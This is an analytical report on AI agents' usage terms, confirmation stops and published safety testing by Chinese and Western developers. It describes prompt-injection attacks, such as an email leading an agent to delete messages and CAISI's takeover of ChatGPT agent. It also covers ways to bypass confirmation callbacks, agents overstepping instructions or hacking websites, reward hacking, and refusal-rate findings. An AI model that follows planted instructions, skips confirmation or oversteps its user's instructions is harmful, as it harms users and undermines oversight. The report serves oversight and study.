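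The English terms are almost two years newer, however, so age may explain some of the differences. Moonshot's terms are newer than either Z.ai text and exist in both English and Chinese, yet they contain the same bans on opposing the constitution's basic principles, damaging national honour and undermining religious policy. Neither age nor language can therefore explain why Z.ai's English terms lack these bans. The reason is probably that they serve a different market. Moonshot also divides its users by location, sending those outside mainland China to a different site with its own terms.

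The age of the terms explains the differences in their sanctions rules better than whether they are for foreign or mainland users. Z.ai's English terms cite many blacklists and exclude users in Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Crimea, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia. Its older Chinese agreement has only a general ban on passing the technology to restricted countries and people. But Moonshot's new mainland terms also have a detailed sanctions clause.

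### Enforcement and liability

OpenAI's guide doesn't mention any penalties. Alibaba says it finds violations through automated systems, human review and user reports. It may first contact a user for a "detailed review" and ask for changes, and it may cut off users who break the rules repeatedly or seriously. Its penalties range from warnings to legal action.

Moonshot gives itself more freedom to act against users. It can decide on its own, from a user's information and behaviour, that they have broken the rules, and act without notice. It may close the account, cancel paid benefits without compensation, bar the user from registering again and announce the result. Users can appeal by email. Moonshot adds that it cannot guarantee that it will detect every illegal act, and that it may deal with illegal content but is not obliged to.

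Z.ai's English terms let the company review how customers use the service, ask them for an explanation and restrict their access if the answer is late or inadequate. The company can also delete some harmful content without warning. The Chinese agreement gives it similar powers and also lets Zhipu AI report prohibited content to the authorities. The English clauses on breach cover deletion, restrictions and compensation, but don't mention such reports.

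The contracts also settle who pays when something goes wrong. Moonshot warns that actions taken in response to a user's request "may not execute as you expect", and caps its direct liability at the total fees the user has paid. For free users, the cap is zero unless the law overrides it. Users who break the rules must compensate Moonshot in full for its losses, including fines. Z.ai's cap is six months' fees for the service concerned or $100, whichever is greater. Under Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026), which cover its international customers, users accept "full responsibility for all consequences" of their use.

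All these texts set out what a company may do. They contain no figures on how many users a company has warned or accounts it has closed, so readers can't tell how often, if ever, the company enforces each rule.

Alibaba's policy explicitly covers commercial use of its open-source models, but it has no more control over downloaded copies than Z.ai has over copies of its phone agent. To enforce the policy, Alibaba would have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and sue, and it might then face the same question about the licence as Z.ai.

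## When the agent must stop and ask

A mid-task stop halts the agent before it pays, deletes or sends something, so that a person can decide whether it goes ahead. It takes effect earlier than a usage policy, which works only if users obey it or the company catches them. Chinese and Western developers publish fairly similar lists of actions that require a stop. They differ more in who controls the stop, and few of them have measured how reliably their agents stop.

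### Open-AutoGLM

Z.ai's phone agent has two kinds of stop, both normally triggered by the model. *Deep Dive into Open-AutoGLM Workflow* (2026), a programmer's walkthrough of the source code, describes how the program turns each model reply into an action, such as a tap, and passes it to code called the action handler.

Z.ai instructs the model to attach a short message to any tap on a button that involves property, payment or privacy. If the handler finds a message, it passes the text to the confirmation callback before carrying out the tap. The callback is a function that returns yes to allow the tap or no to end the task. If there is no message, the handler carries out the tap without confirmation, because it has no list of dangerous buttons to check against.

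For a login or a captcha, the model chooses the Take_over action. The sample code in *Open-AutoGLM* then prints a request to the user and waits for them to press Enter. It doesn't check that the user did anything. It takes a new screenshot, and the model has to work out from the picture whether the login succeeded.

Payment pages often lead to a takeover for a different reason. Android lets apps block screenshots of sensitive screens, and many banking and payment apps do so. The screenshot is then black, so a model that decides where to tap by looking at the screen can't find the "pay" button and hands the phone to the user. This is probably the most reliable stop in the design because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a risk, but the app's owner provides it, not Z.ai. Some Chinese apps let users pay small sums without a password, so a tap on an ordinary-looking order page may spend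 the money. If the app doesn't block screenshots of that page, only the model's message can trigger a stop.

If the program can't parse the model's answer, it treats the task as finished. This prevents a stray tap, but the program may report success on an order it never placed.

Whoever builds the agent into a product supplies the callback, the function that asks for confirmation. The unmodified program calls it whenever the model marks a tap, but Z.ai can't guarantee that the model marks every payment or that the callback asks a person. The sample callback prints the question in a terminal window and waits for someone to type "y", which suits a programmer at a desk. A business running phones unattended would have to send the question to the customer or write a callback that always agrees. It can also edit the instructions that tell the model what to mark, since Z.ai invites developers to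 adapt those files.

Z.ai has more control over its finished AutoGLM app, which ran on the company's cloud computers when the AI Agent Index examined it. Besides stopping for logins and payments, the app needed the user's input on whether to publish a blog post, according to the Index's AutoGLM entry, and the user could pause or stop it at any time.

### ByteDance's six categories

ByteDance published a security white paper for its Doubao phone assistant at about the time of the first Doubao phone, in December 2025. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), an English translation by a company that works on confidential computing, gives the rules on confirmation. If the phone is locked, the user must authenticate before the assistant performs advanced operations or looks up sensitive data. Operations on sensitive user data need the user's explicit confirmation. High-risk operations need "secondary confirmation",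 and the white paper sorts them into six categories:

- permissions and privacy management
- financial and transaction operations
- system and device control
- operations related to legal and compliance requirements
- high-risk irreversible operations
- health and medical data processing

The list covers most of what could go badly wrong on a phone, but ByteDance gives no examples. A lunch order is a transaction, so on a literal reading it needs secondary confirmation however little it costs. The legal category is harder to interpret, since it might cover accepting a contract on the user's behalf, or only operations for which the law already requires consent. It is also unclear whether "secondary" means asking again after an earlier approval, or asking once after the user's original request.

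ByteDance also describes a cloud service that filters its models' inputs and outputs. Among other problems, it looks for "intent-execution deviation", meaning that the agent does something other than what the user asked. Such a filter could catch a mistaken order that the model considered routine. ByteDance runs the assistant as part of the phone's software, so users can't replace the confirmation step as they could in Open-AutoGLM. The company has also withdrawn the assistant from financial apps. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) dates the withdrawal to days after launch.

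The Chinese phone maker vivo separates two reasons for stopping. The agent in its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) uses an action called "clarify" when an instruction is unclear, such as a request that could mean either of two restaurants. It uses "call_user" for actions whose consequences it isn't entitled to accept for the user, such as a payment or a deletion. The agent then pauses at the critical screen, gives a reason and hands over control. vivo also runs a safety audit, separate from the model, that blocks actions involving private data, money or prohibited content. The company used this audit to protect its own phones during training and ships the same system to customers. A payment that the model fails to flag therefore still goes through a second check, which Open-AutoGLM's handler doesn't provide.

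Training can also discourage an agent from asking. vivo's reward for a whole task is the average of two fractions: the share of necessary sub-goals reached, and the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. An agent that reaches all eight sub-goals in eight steps scores 1. If it also asks two questions that the judging model considers unnecessary, it takes ten steps and scores 0.9. This incentive is sensible if the judging model can tell needless questions from useful ones, but otherwise the agent learns not to ask. vivo partly guards against this by penalizing the agent for drifting too far from its earlier training, which taught it when to ask.

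Some Chinese guidance is much more concrete. Kunpeng, Huawei's server-computing business, publishes *Mandatory Manual Confirmation for All Critical/High-Risk Operations* for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. The document lists the commands that need a human's approval, including those that wipe a disk, change login settings or send passwords to an outside server. A programmer can turn this list directly into a filter, whereas a model or a person has to interpret ByteDance's six categories.

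### OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Opera

OpenAI's browser agent Operator, launched in January 2025 and later folded into ChatGPT agent, asked the user for confirmation late in a task. *OpenAI Operator 系统提示词(中文翻译)*, an unofficial source published by the Chinese blogger Baoyu, purports to give its hidden instructions. According to this text, Operator had to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, deleting something, booking an appointment or sending a message, but not before adding goods to a basket. Users had to solve captchas themselves. Operator also had to ignore instructions that appeared on the screen, and check with the user before following any that came from an email or a website.

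OpenAI described two further safeguards when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The first, watch mode, required the user to supervise certain critical tasks, such as sending email. In Operator's version, the agent paused on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or moved to another page. For the second, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, even if the user was ready to approve them. The purported instructions for Operator also tell it to refuse tasks involving alcohol, cigarettes, weapons or gambling.

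Developers who build on OpenAI's models face a choice like that of Open-AutoGLM's integrators, but with a safer starting point. A sample program in OpenAI's developer guide limits the agent to six steps and checks each action before carrying it out. The sample stops if OpenAI's service raises a safety check, so a developer who copies it carelessly gets an agent that gives up too easily. OpenAI advises developers to add a human approval callback only when their application "can handle" it. With Open-AutoGLM, a developer who carelessly replaces the callback may get an agent that never asks.

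Google relies partly on contract to ensure that users are asked for confirmation. Its computer-use model for developers, released in October 2025, can flag a proposed action as requiring confirmation. The developer must then ask the end user, and Google's terms forbid bypassing this step. Google can enforce this against its customers because the model runs on its servers, whereas Z.ai has no such control over people who download its phone agent.

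When Anthropic introduced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic's coding agent was stricter at first. By default, it asked before every file change and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that an automated check would by default replace approval of each action in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

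OpenAI's Dots also let users make part of the decision in advance, by setting limits on what a Dot may do on its own. Opera's Neon keeps the older pattern of pausing before transactions and downloads.

### Ordering lunch with three agents

Suppose a user asks for the same lunch as last time, delivered to the office, with a note asking the courier to leave it at reception. The table marks where the published designs call for the agent to stop and ask. Operator is no longer sold, but its rules are the most specific of the Western ones.

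| Step | Open-AutoGLM | Doubao phone assistant | OpenAI's Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the task | No stop | Authentication if the phone is locked | No stop |
| Sign in to the delivery service | Takeover | Not specified | Takeover for the password and any captcha |
| Find the meal and add it to the basket | No stop | No stop specified | No stop |
| Place the order | Confirmation, if the model marks the tap | Secondary confirmation, as a transaction | Confirmation |
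| Pay | Takeover, if the page comes out black | Secondary confirmation, possibly the same one | No further stop if the site has a saved card |
| Send the note to the courier | Confirmation, if the model marks the tap | No category clearly covers it | Confirmation |

All three let the agent shop freely until they step in near the payment, and it can do a lot before then. A Chinese newspaper's December 2025 report on the Doubao phone describes a blogger's test video in which the assistant opened several shopping platforms in turn, compared prices and ordered the cheapest item. Delegating this task would have been pointless if the assistant had stopped to ask the user at each platform.

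The designs differ more on the note to the courier than on the payment. Operator's rule covers any outgoing message, while ByteDance's categories mostly concern money, data and settings. Neither a harmless note nor an embarrassing message to the user's boss fits those categories well. ByteDance also promises more generally that the assistant will ask when an action may significantly affect the user's important interests, but the assistant has to judge what is important.

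A confirmation message also helps only if it includes the facts the user needs. "Pay 32 yuan for lunch?" leaves out that the food is going to an old address. In Open-AutoGLM, the model writes the message, and the sample callback shows the user nothing else. The user could check the order page before answering, but only if they had the phone with them. If the last lunch included a beer, Operator would refuse the order under its purported rules, no matter how carefully the user had read it.

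### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI published the most direct measurement in its system card for Operator. In tests on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of cases on average. OpenAI chose and graded the tasks itself, and the figure describes a model from early 2025.

vivo has a newer and more demanding test, but it mixes asking with everything else. MobileGUI-VBench consists of 150 requests across 40 apps, run on real phones. In close to 40% of them, the agent is supposed to stop at some point and consult the user. An agent fails if it passes a decision about money or private data without handing over, even if it completes the errand. Several judging models score each run, and human experts settle the cases on which they disagree.

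| Model | Developer | MobileGUI-VBench | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueLM-GUI | vivo | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| Seed2.1-Pro | ByteDance | 82.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| GLM5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 64.2% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 56.9% | 63.8% |

AndroidWorld is a standard test of whether an agent can complete tasks on an emulated Android phone. Alibaba's model does slightly better than vivo's on it but scores 23 points lower on vivo's own benchmark, MobileGUI-VBench. vivo concludes that a model can be good at carrying out tasks without being in the habit of stopping to ask. That is plausible, but vivo's benchmark also contains more tasks in which one result feeds into the next. vivo also designed the benchmark around its own models' failures, which it was training them to avoid, so its model had an advantage.

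vivo doesn't publish a separate score for the requests that require a question. Some limits follow from the totals. About 60 of the 150 requests are of this kind, and BlueLM-GUI failed about 19 overall. If all 19 failures were among those 60, it succeeded on 41 of them, or 68%. If none were, it succeeded on all 60. For Claude Opus 4.8, which failed about 65 requests, the possible range runs from zero to 100%, so the table can't show whether it rarely asks or is just bad at operating Chinese apps. The scores also belong to models that vivo connected to its own test system. ByteDance's 82.3% is not a result for the Doubao assistant, which adds its own confirmations and filters.

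*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Tencent researchers, labels sensitive tasks more finely. It sorts tasks into those an agent may complete, those it must confirm first and those it should never do automatically. The paper draws the underlying principle from an Anthropic post on Claude Code, which it cites. The Implementation Opinions, a policy document on agents that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026, also divide decisions into three classes.

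Li and colleagues wrote 30 exploratory safety tasks and examined the record of each run as well as the agent's final answer. An agent that asks politely after it has already sent the email fails. They tested four pairings of a planning model with a model that operates the screen. The table gives the share of dangerous actions that each pairing refused:

| Planning model | Paired with AutoGLM-Phone | Paired with Seed2.0-Pro |
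|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| HY3-preview | 90.0% | 90.0% |

On 30 tasks, these rates correspond to 24, 26, 27 and 27 refusals. The best and worst pairings differ by only three tasks, and their exact 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (roughly 73% to 98% and 61% to 92%). The results are therefore weak evidence for Li and colleagues' view that Tencent's HY3 is the more cautious planner. They also measure refusal, not asking, so a useless agent that refused every request would score 100%. Li and colleagues tracked whether agents asked too late but did not report a rate.

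Z.ai has published the design of its confirmations but no figure for how reliably its app asks for them. The AI Agent Index found no such figure, as of the end of 2025, for the listed agents from Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Opera, SAP or Perplexity, and ByteDance's account of its six categories doesn't give one either. A buyer comparing the Doubao assistant with Opera's Neon can learn what each is supposed to ask about, but not which one asks more reliably.

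### Whether people read the prompts

Even a perfect score on these tests would not stop people from getting used to pressing "yes". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Changkun Ou, who writes a programming blog, argues that fatigue makes approving each action no safer than having no approval.

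The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users approve commands without reading them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too. Anthropic offers a more informative comparison, reporting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. People evidently read some of what the agent shows them, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

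Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Fatigue partly explains why testers missed dangerous commands. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they missed most of them even early on, so the larger problem was that they weren't reading carefully or didn't understand what they read. They also had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so people protecting their own files might do better.

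The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the same were true of real users, also asking them about every command would interrupt them far more often and add almost no safety.

Permission prompts also lead people to turn the safeguard off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

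Anthropic has software review most of the agent's actions and involves the user only after repeated blocks. In the version the company described in March, read-only actions, such as opening a file, and edits inside the project folder went ahead without review. A classifier checked everything else. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. After the classifier blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude stopped and asked the user.

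The classifier worked in two stages. A fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, and a slower second stage cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a command as destructive but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as permission for it. Anthropic has since strengthened the check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

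Results from everyday use are consistent with the experiment but less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer approval prompts, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

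The phone-agent developers have mostly answered the objection by limiting how often their agents ask. Operator asked for confirmation at checkout but not when adding items to the basket. ByteDance reserves secondary confirmation for its six categories, and Tencent's agent runs tasks labelled safe without pausing. vivo argues that deciding for the user when confirmation was needed is usually worse than stopping to ask, and its judges check whether the agent consulted the user at the right moments.

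Ou's conclusion is too strong for products like these. Anthropic's testers were reading shell commands, sometimes dozens in a session. A lunch order might need one plainly worded question about the user's own money. People may well read that more carefully, though vivo and Tencent tested only whether models stop, not how users respond. The contrast would weaken if a phone agent asked at every screen, or if its user ordered lunch through it every day for a year and approved the same message each time.

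## What developers disclose about risks and tests

Developers can state on a help page that an agent stops before making a payment, but users need test results to learn how often it fails to stop or how easily a stranger can take control of it. The big American labs publish some of these results in system cards. Chinese developers publish long lists of capability results and, for consumer products, promises about data protection. Much of the public evidence on how safely Chinese agents behave comes from tests by third parties.

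### American system cards

OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT agent when it released the product in July 2025. The card covers the agent's actions as well as the model's text. It describes risks such as instructions planted by attackers, harmful tasks and damaging mistakes, along with the safeguards against each. As a precaution, OpenAI also classed the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

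Outside testers found problems after the launch documents were published. In September 2025 OpenAI said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. By combining these with a prompt injection, the researchers could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on sites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

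When Anthropic introduced Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it published results from 123 test cases that its staff had run, covering 29 kinds of attack. Planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. In one case, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the unprotected agent deleted them without asking.

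Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that uses only strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when the attacker had ten tries, and 63% of the time when the attacker had a hundred. Single attempts succeeded about one time in eight against both OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

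If each attack attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99% of the time. The actual rate for a hundred attempts is much lower, which suggests that attacks almost never worked in some test scenarios and worked quickly in others. Publishing only the single-attempt rate would make an agent look 13 times safer than publishing only the hundred-attempt rate. Several generations of models have followed, so these figures are more useful for interpreting a system card than for choosing an agent in late 2026.

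Anthropic has also published unflattering judgements of its own systems. Its August 2026 Risk Report raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes environments" from very low to low, according to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a vendor's blog post. The company also disclosed that its benchmark for dangerous research ability had saturated, meaning that models now score too high on it to be distinguished. The post's title mentions "agents killing agents", which presumably means ending another program's process, since the post advises businesses to review process isolation and shutdown controls.

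Other Western developers are less forthcoming. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, sent a survey to nine companies for its July 2026 grades. Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside reviewers then graded all nine on 37 indicators, largely from public material. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, is also missing from the AI Agent Index, the most detailed survey of agent documents.

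Safety frameworks have spread faster than agent tests. At least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But a framework describes what a company intends to do, so having one is not evidence of a good result.

### The Doubao white paper

ByteDance's white paper on its Doubao phone assistant is mainly about who can read the user's data. It is closer to the security white papers that Western companies write for business customers than to a system card. Phala presents its English version of the paper as a faithful translation but adds a passage praising ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 model. The benchmark claims in that passage are therefore not part of ByteDance's safety case.

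Some of the assistant's models run on the phone. They recognise text in images, search the user's data and summarise local pictures and videos, so highly sensitive material does not have to leave the phone. The phone stores these models encrypted and relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware isolated from the main operating system. If the system detects an attack by software with high-level privileges, it does not decrypt the models.

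Other requests go to ByteDance's cloud. The phone and the server first check each other's identity and agree on a one-time encryption key. The service replaces the user's account and device numbers with pseudonyms and masks details that directly identify a person. After the model answers, ByteDance destroys both the key and the request data. Data that stays in the cloud is encrypted with AES-256-GCM, a standard and well-regarded method, using separate keys for each user.

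ByteDance promises not to train models on sensitive user data. It says it uses original user data only to process requests and keeps any business data generated in the process separate from its training data. It also promises users control over Global Memory, an optional feature that records phone activity so that they can look it up later. They can exclude apps, set hours or places in which it doesn't record, and delete stored records.

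Outsiders can't yet check most of this. ByteDance runs "key cloud services" in containers that isolate data even from the surrounding system. It is still building remote attestation, which would let others verify what software a server is running, and describes this as long-term work. Until that exists, users have to trust the company's account of what happens on its servers, as is normal for cloud services, including American ones.

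The white paper contains much less about the agent's own behaviour. The cloud filter that checks for "intent-execution deviation" also looks for prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information. ByteDance gives no figures for how many attacks the filter catches or how often it blocks harmless requests. Before launch, professional testers also examine the company's cloud systems using a standard list of common web vulnerabilities. ByteDance doesn't publish their findings.

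Encryption doesn't solve these problems. Suppose a restaurant's page in a delivery app contains a planted instruction to post the user's home address and phone number in a public review. The assistant could follow it even if the connection were perfectly encrypted. The white paper explains how ByteDance protects screenshots from interception on the network, but not how often the assistant would follow a planted instruction like this one.

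### Benchmarks without safety results

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, compares it with Chinese and American rivals on 16 benchmarks, mostly for coding and agent work. The card has no safety section and doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests, follows planted instructions or does things its user didn't ask for.

The card briefly mentions misbehaviour in the details of its test setup. For a coding test, Z.ai used fixed rules and a language model to block "malicious behaviors" such as unauthorised downloads. To prevent cheating in the hacking tests, it limited which websites the agent could reach. Z.ai evidently knew that an agent might break rules to get a better score. These precautions protect the scores, but the card gives no indication of how often the agent tried to break the rules.

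Z.ai's disclosures for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had similar gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the developer's results with the government's in each area. Z.ai had reported results for coding, but not for cyberattack ability, agent security or safeguards against misuse.

Tencent's researchers are an exception, though they publish as scientists rather than as makers of a particular product. Li and colleagues ran 30 exploratory safety tasks, which produced refusal rates of 80% to 90%. Five of their six results tables cover success rates, steps and speed, and one covers safety. They describe the safety tasks as an early test of the method, not a certification. Many of the same researchers also worked on a much larger study that tested Chinese and Western models on the same decisions.

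DeepSeek has also published safety results, in the supplementary material to its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. They compare the safety of R1's answers with that of Western models, but the tests treated R1 as a chatbot, so they are little help in judging an agent. The contents page of *AI Safety in China*, published by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, lists October 2026 briefs on how DeepSeek mitigates "agentic reward hacking" (gaming the score used in training instead of doing the task) and how Moonshot's Kimi "curbs cyber offense". Both companies have therefore worked on problems that matter for agents, although at the end of 2025 the AI Agent Index found no published safety tests for the agents of Moonshot, Alibaba or MiniMax.

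ByteDance has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to its model team, Seed. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists mostly data duties, such as sourcing, cleaning and checking the quality of training material. The department may also test agents, but having "safety" in its name isn't evidence that it does.

Some Chinese developers work on agent safety without publishing their work, so a lack of documents doesn't prove that a developer does no safety work. Alex Colville visited several labs in spring 2026 and described the trip in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. One developer who trained agents told the visitors that the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. That team had written an internal safety framework and drawn on work by METR, an American organisation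 that tests AI systems. At Moonshot, technicians called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study superintelligence when the company had so little computing power. These accounts come from a few conversations with people who were trying to make a good impression.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* gives a second explanation, from Chinese interviewees. Several argued that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. The report also concludes that the labs generally treat safety as a duty to comply with regulation rather than as a research priority.

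Scarce computing power can't fully explain the gap. For the *GLM-5.3* card, Z.ai ran 1,507 tasks in one hacking benchmark with no time limit, and 869 in another with up to six hours each. The larger Tencent study asked each model for a single next action at each of 700 moments, which requires far less computing. Developers with enough computing power for the capability tests could also run a safety test the size of Tencent's.

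### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of how good the model was at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, it would test and strengthen the safeguards and give access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' report on the announcement (2026).

In published results, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5. Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company had also trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, so it must have expected some improvement.

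OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their best hacking models indefinitely, requiring organisations to register before using them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. GLM-5.3's page now shows 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions.

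The partners' two-week head start was short. Google's security team, by comparison, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so defenders had a lot to repair. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which would help their maintainers after the release too.

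Z.ai's disclosure was partly successful. The company warned the public before the release, which few Chinese developers had done, and published hacking scores that it had not reported for GLM-5.2. But the model card contains no results from the two weeks of testing. Someone building an agent on GLM-5.3 cannot read which safeguards Z.ai strengthened, or whether they still work when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

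Z.ai was less open about GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version that can also read images. People used it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. Until then, users couldn't look up the developer's safety record.

### Tests by Chinese institutions

China has a public counterpart to the American labs' safety frameworks. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception by models, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable. A model in the green zone is suitable for normal use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards, and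 one in the red zone should not be developed further or released.

The lab's first round of tests put every model in the green or yellow zone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates the results and adds ways to reduce the risks. The framework shows that Chinese researchers publish on the same catastrophic risks as American researchers, but it doesn't bind ByteDance or Alibaba.

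In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its AI Safety Benchmark to cover agents, loss of control and deception. The first results of the year were for agents that run on devices such as phones. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, these agents rarely produced harmful text, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. An agent may refuse to write a threatening message but still carry out a dangerous instruction that only requires tapping buttons.

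As usual in its tests, CAICT did not name the products, so buyers learn that many agents on the market have a serious weakness, but not which ones. The developers presumably know their own scores, so the tests may still lead to improvements.

Readers can sometimes infer a little about a developer's models from anonymous results. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives the totals as one model with controllable risk, three with low risk, nine with medium and two with high. Only four models were rated better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were rated medium or high risk. The totals don't show whether any Zhipu or DeepSeek models were, because either developer's models could all have been among the best four.

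Other anonymous findings are harder to use. CAICT reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack (a 200% increase), but it did not give the starting rate. The rise could have been from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%.

CAICT planned another round of tests for June and July 2026, which would include AI smartphones. ChinAI reports that companies would volunteer, and that CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects to fail can therefore stay away. Thirteen Chinese companies also signed safety commitments for agents in early February, through an industry alliance that works with CAICT, but buyers can't learn from a commitment how a product performed.

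One Chinese proposal, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, does name the product it tested. A China Mobile team presented the slides to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and gave the open-source agent OpenClaw 9.09 out of 100. Each metric is the share of tests passed, and the final score is a weighted sum of the average metrics in four areas. But the weights (23%, 27%, 25% and 27%) add up to 102%, so a perfect agent would score 102 out of 100. OpenClaw's score would be low even with corrected weights, but the error suggests that the method was still a draft.

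Concordia AI's risk monitor also gives results by name, but for models rather than agent products. Over one year, risk scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas it covers: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then fell, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The highest score for loss of control, the area closest to an agent acting against its user's wishes, rose by 50%. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

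### Chinese and Western agents on the same decisions

The larger Tencent study, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is the best direct comparison of phone agents. It starts from the observation that an agent may avoid harm because it is careful or because it is incompetent. Suppose a user asks for a song and the app demands a paid subscription. A careful agent asks the user, an unsafe one subscribes, and an incompetent one taps a blank part of the screen, which costs nothing but shows no judgement.

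The researchers recorded 4,512 runs on real Android phones and picked out 700 moments when the next action mattered for safety. Each model received the user's request, the recent history and the current screen, and had to choose one action. Software compared the chosen action with a safe and an unsafe reference action, and labeled it useless if it matched neither. The software could not score 16 moments, which left 684.

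| Model | Developer | Safe | Unsafe | Useless | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | ByteDance | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | Z.ai | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Moonshot | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
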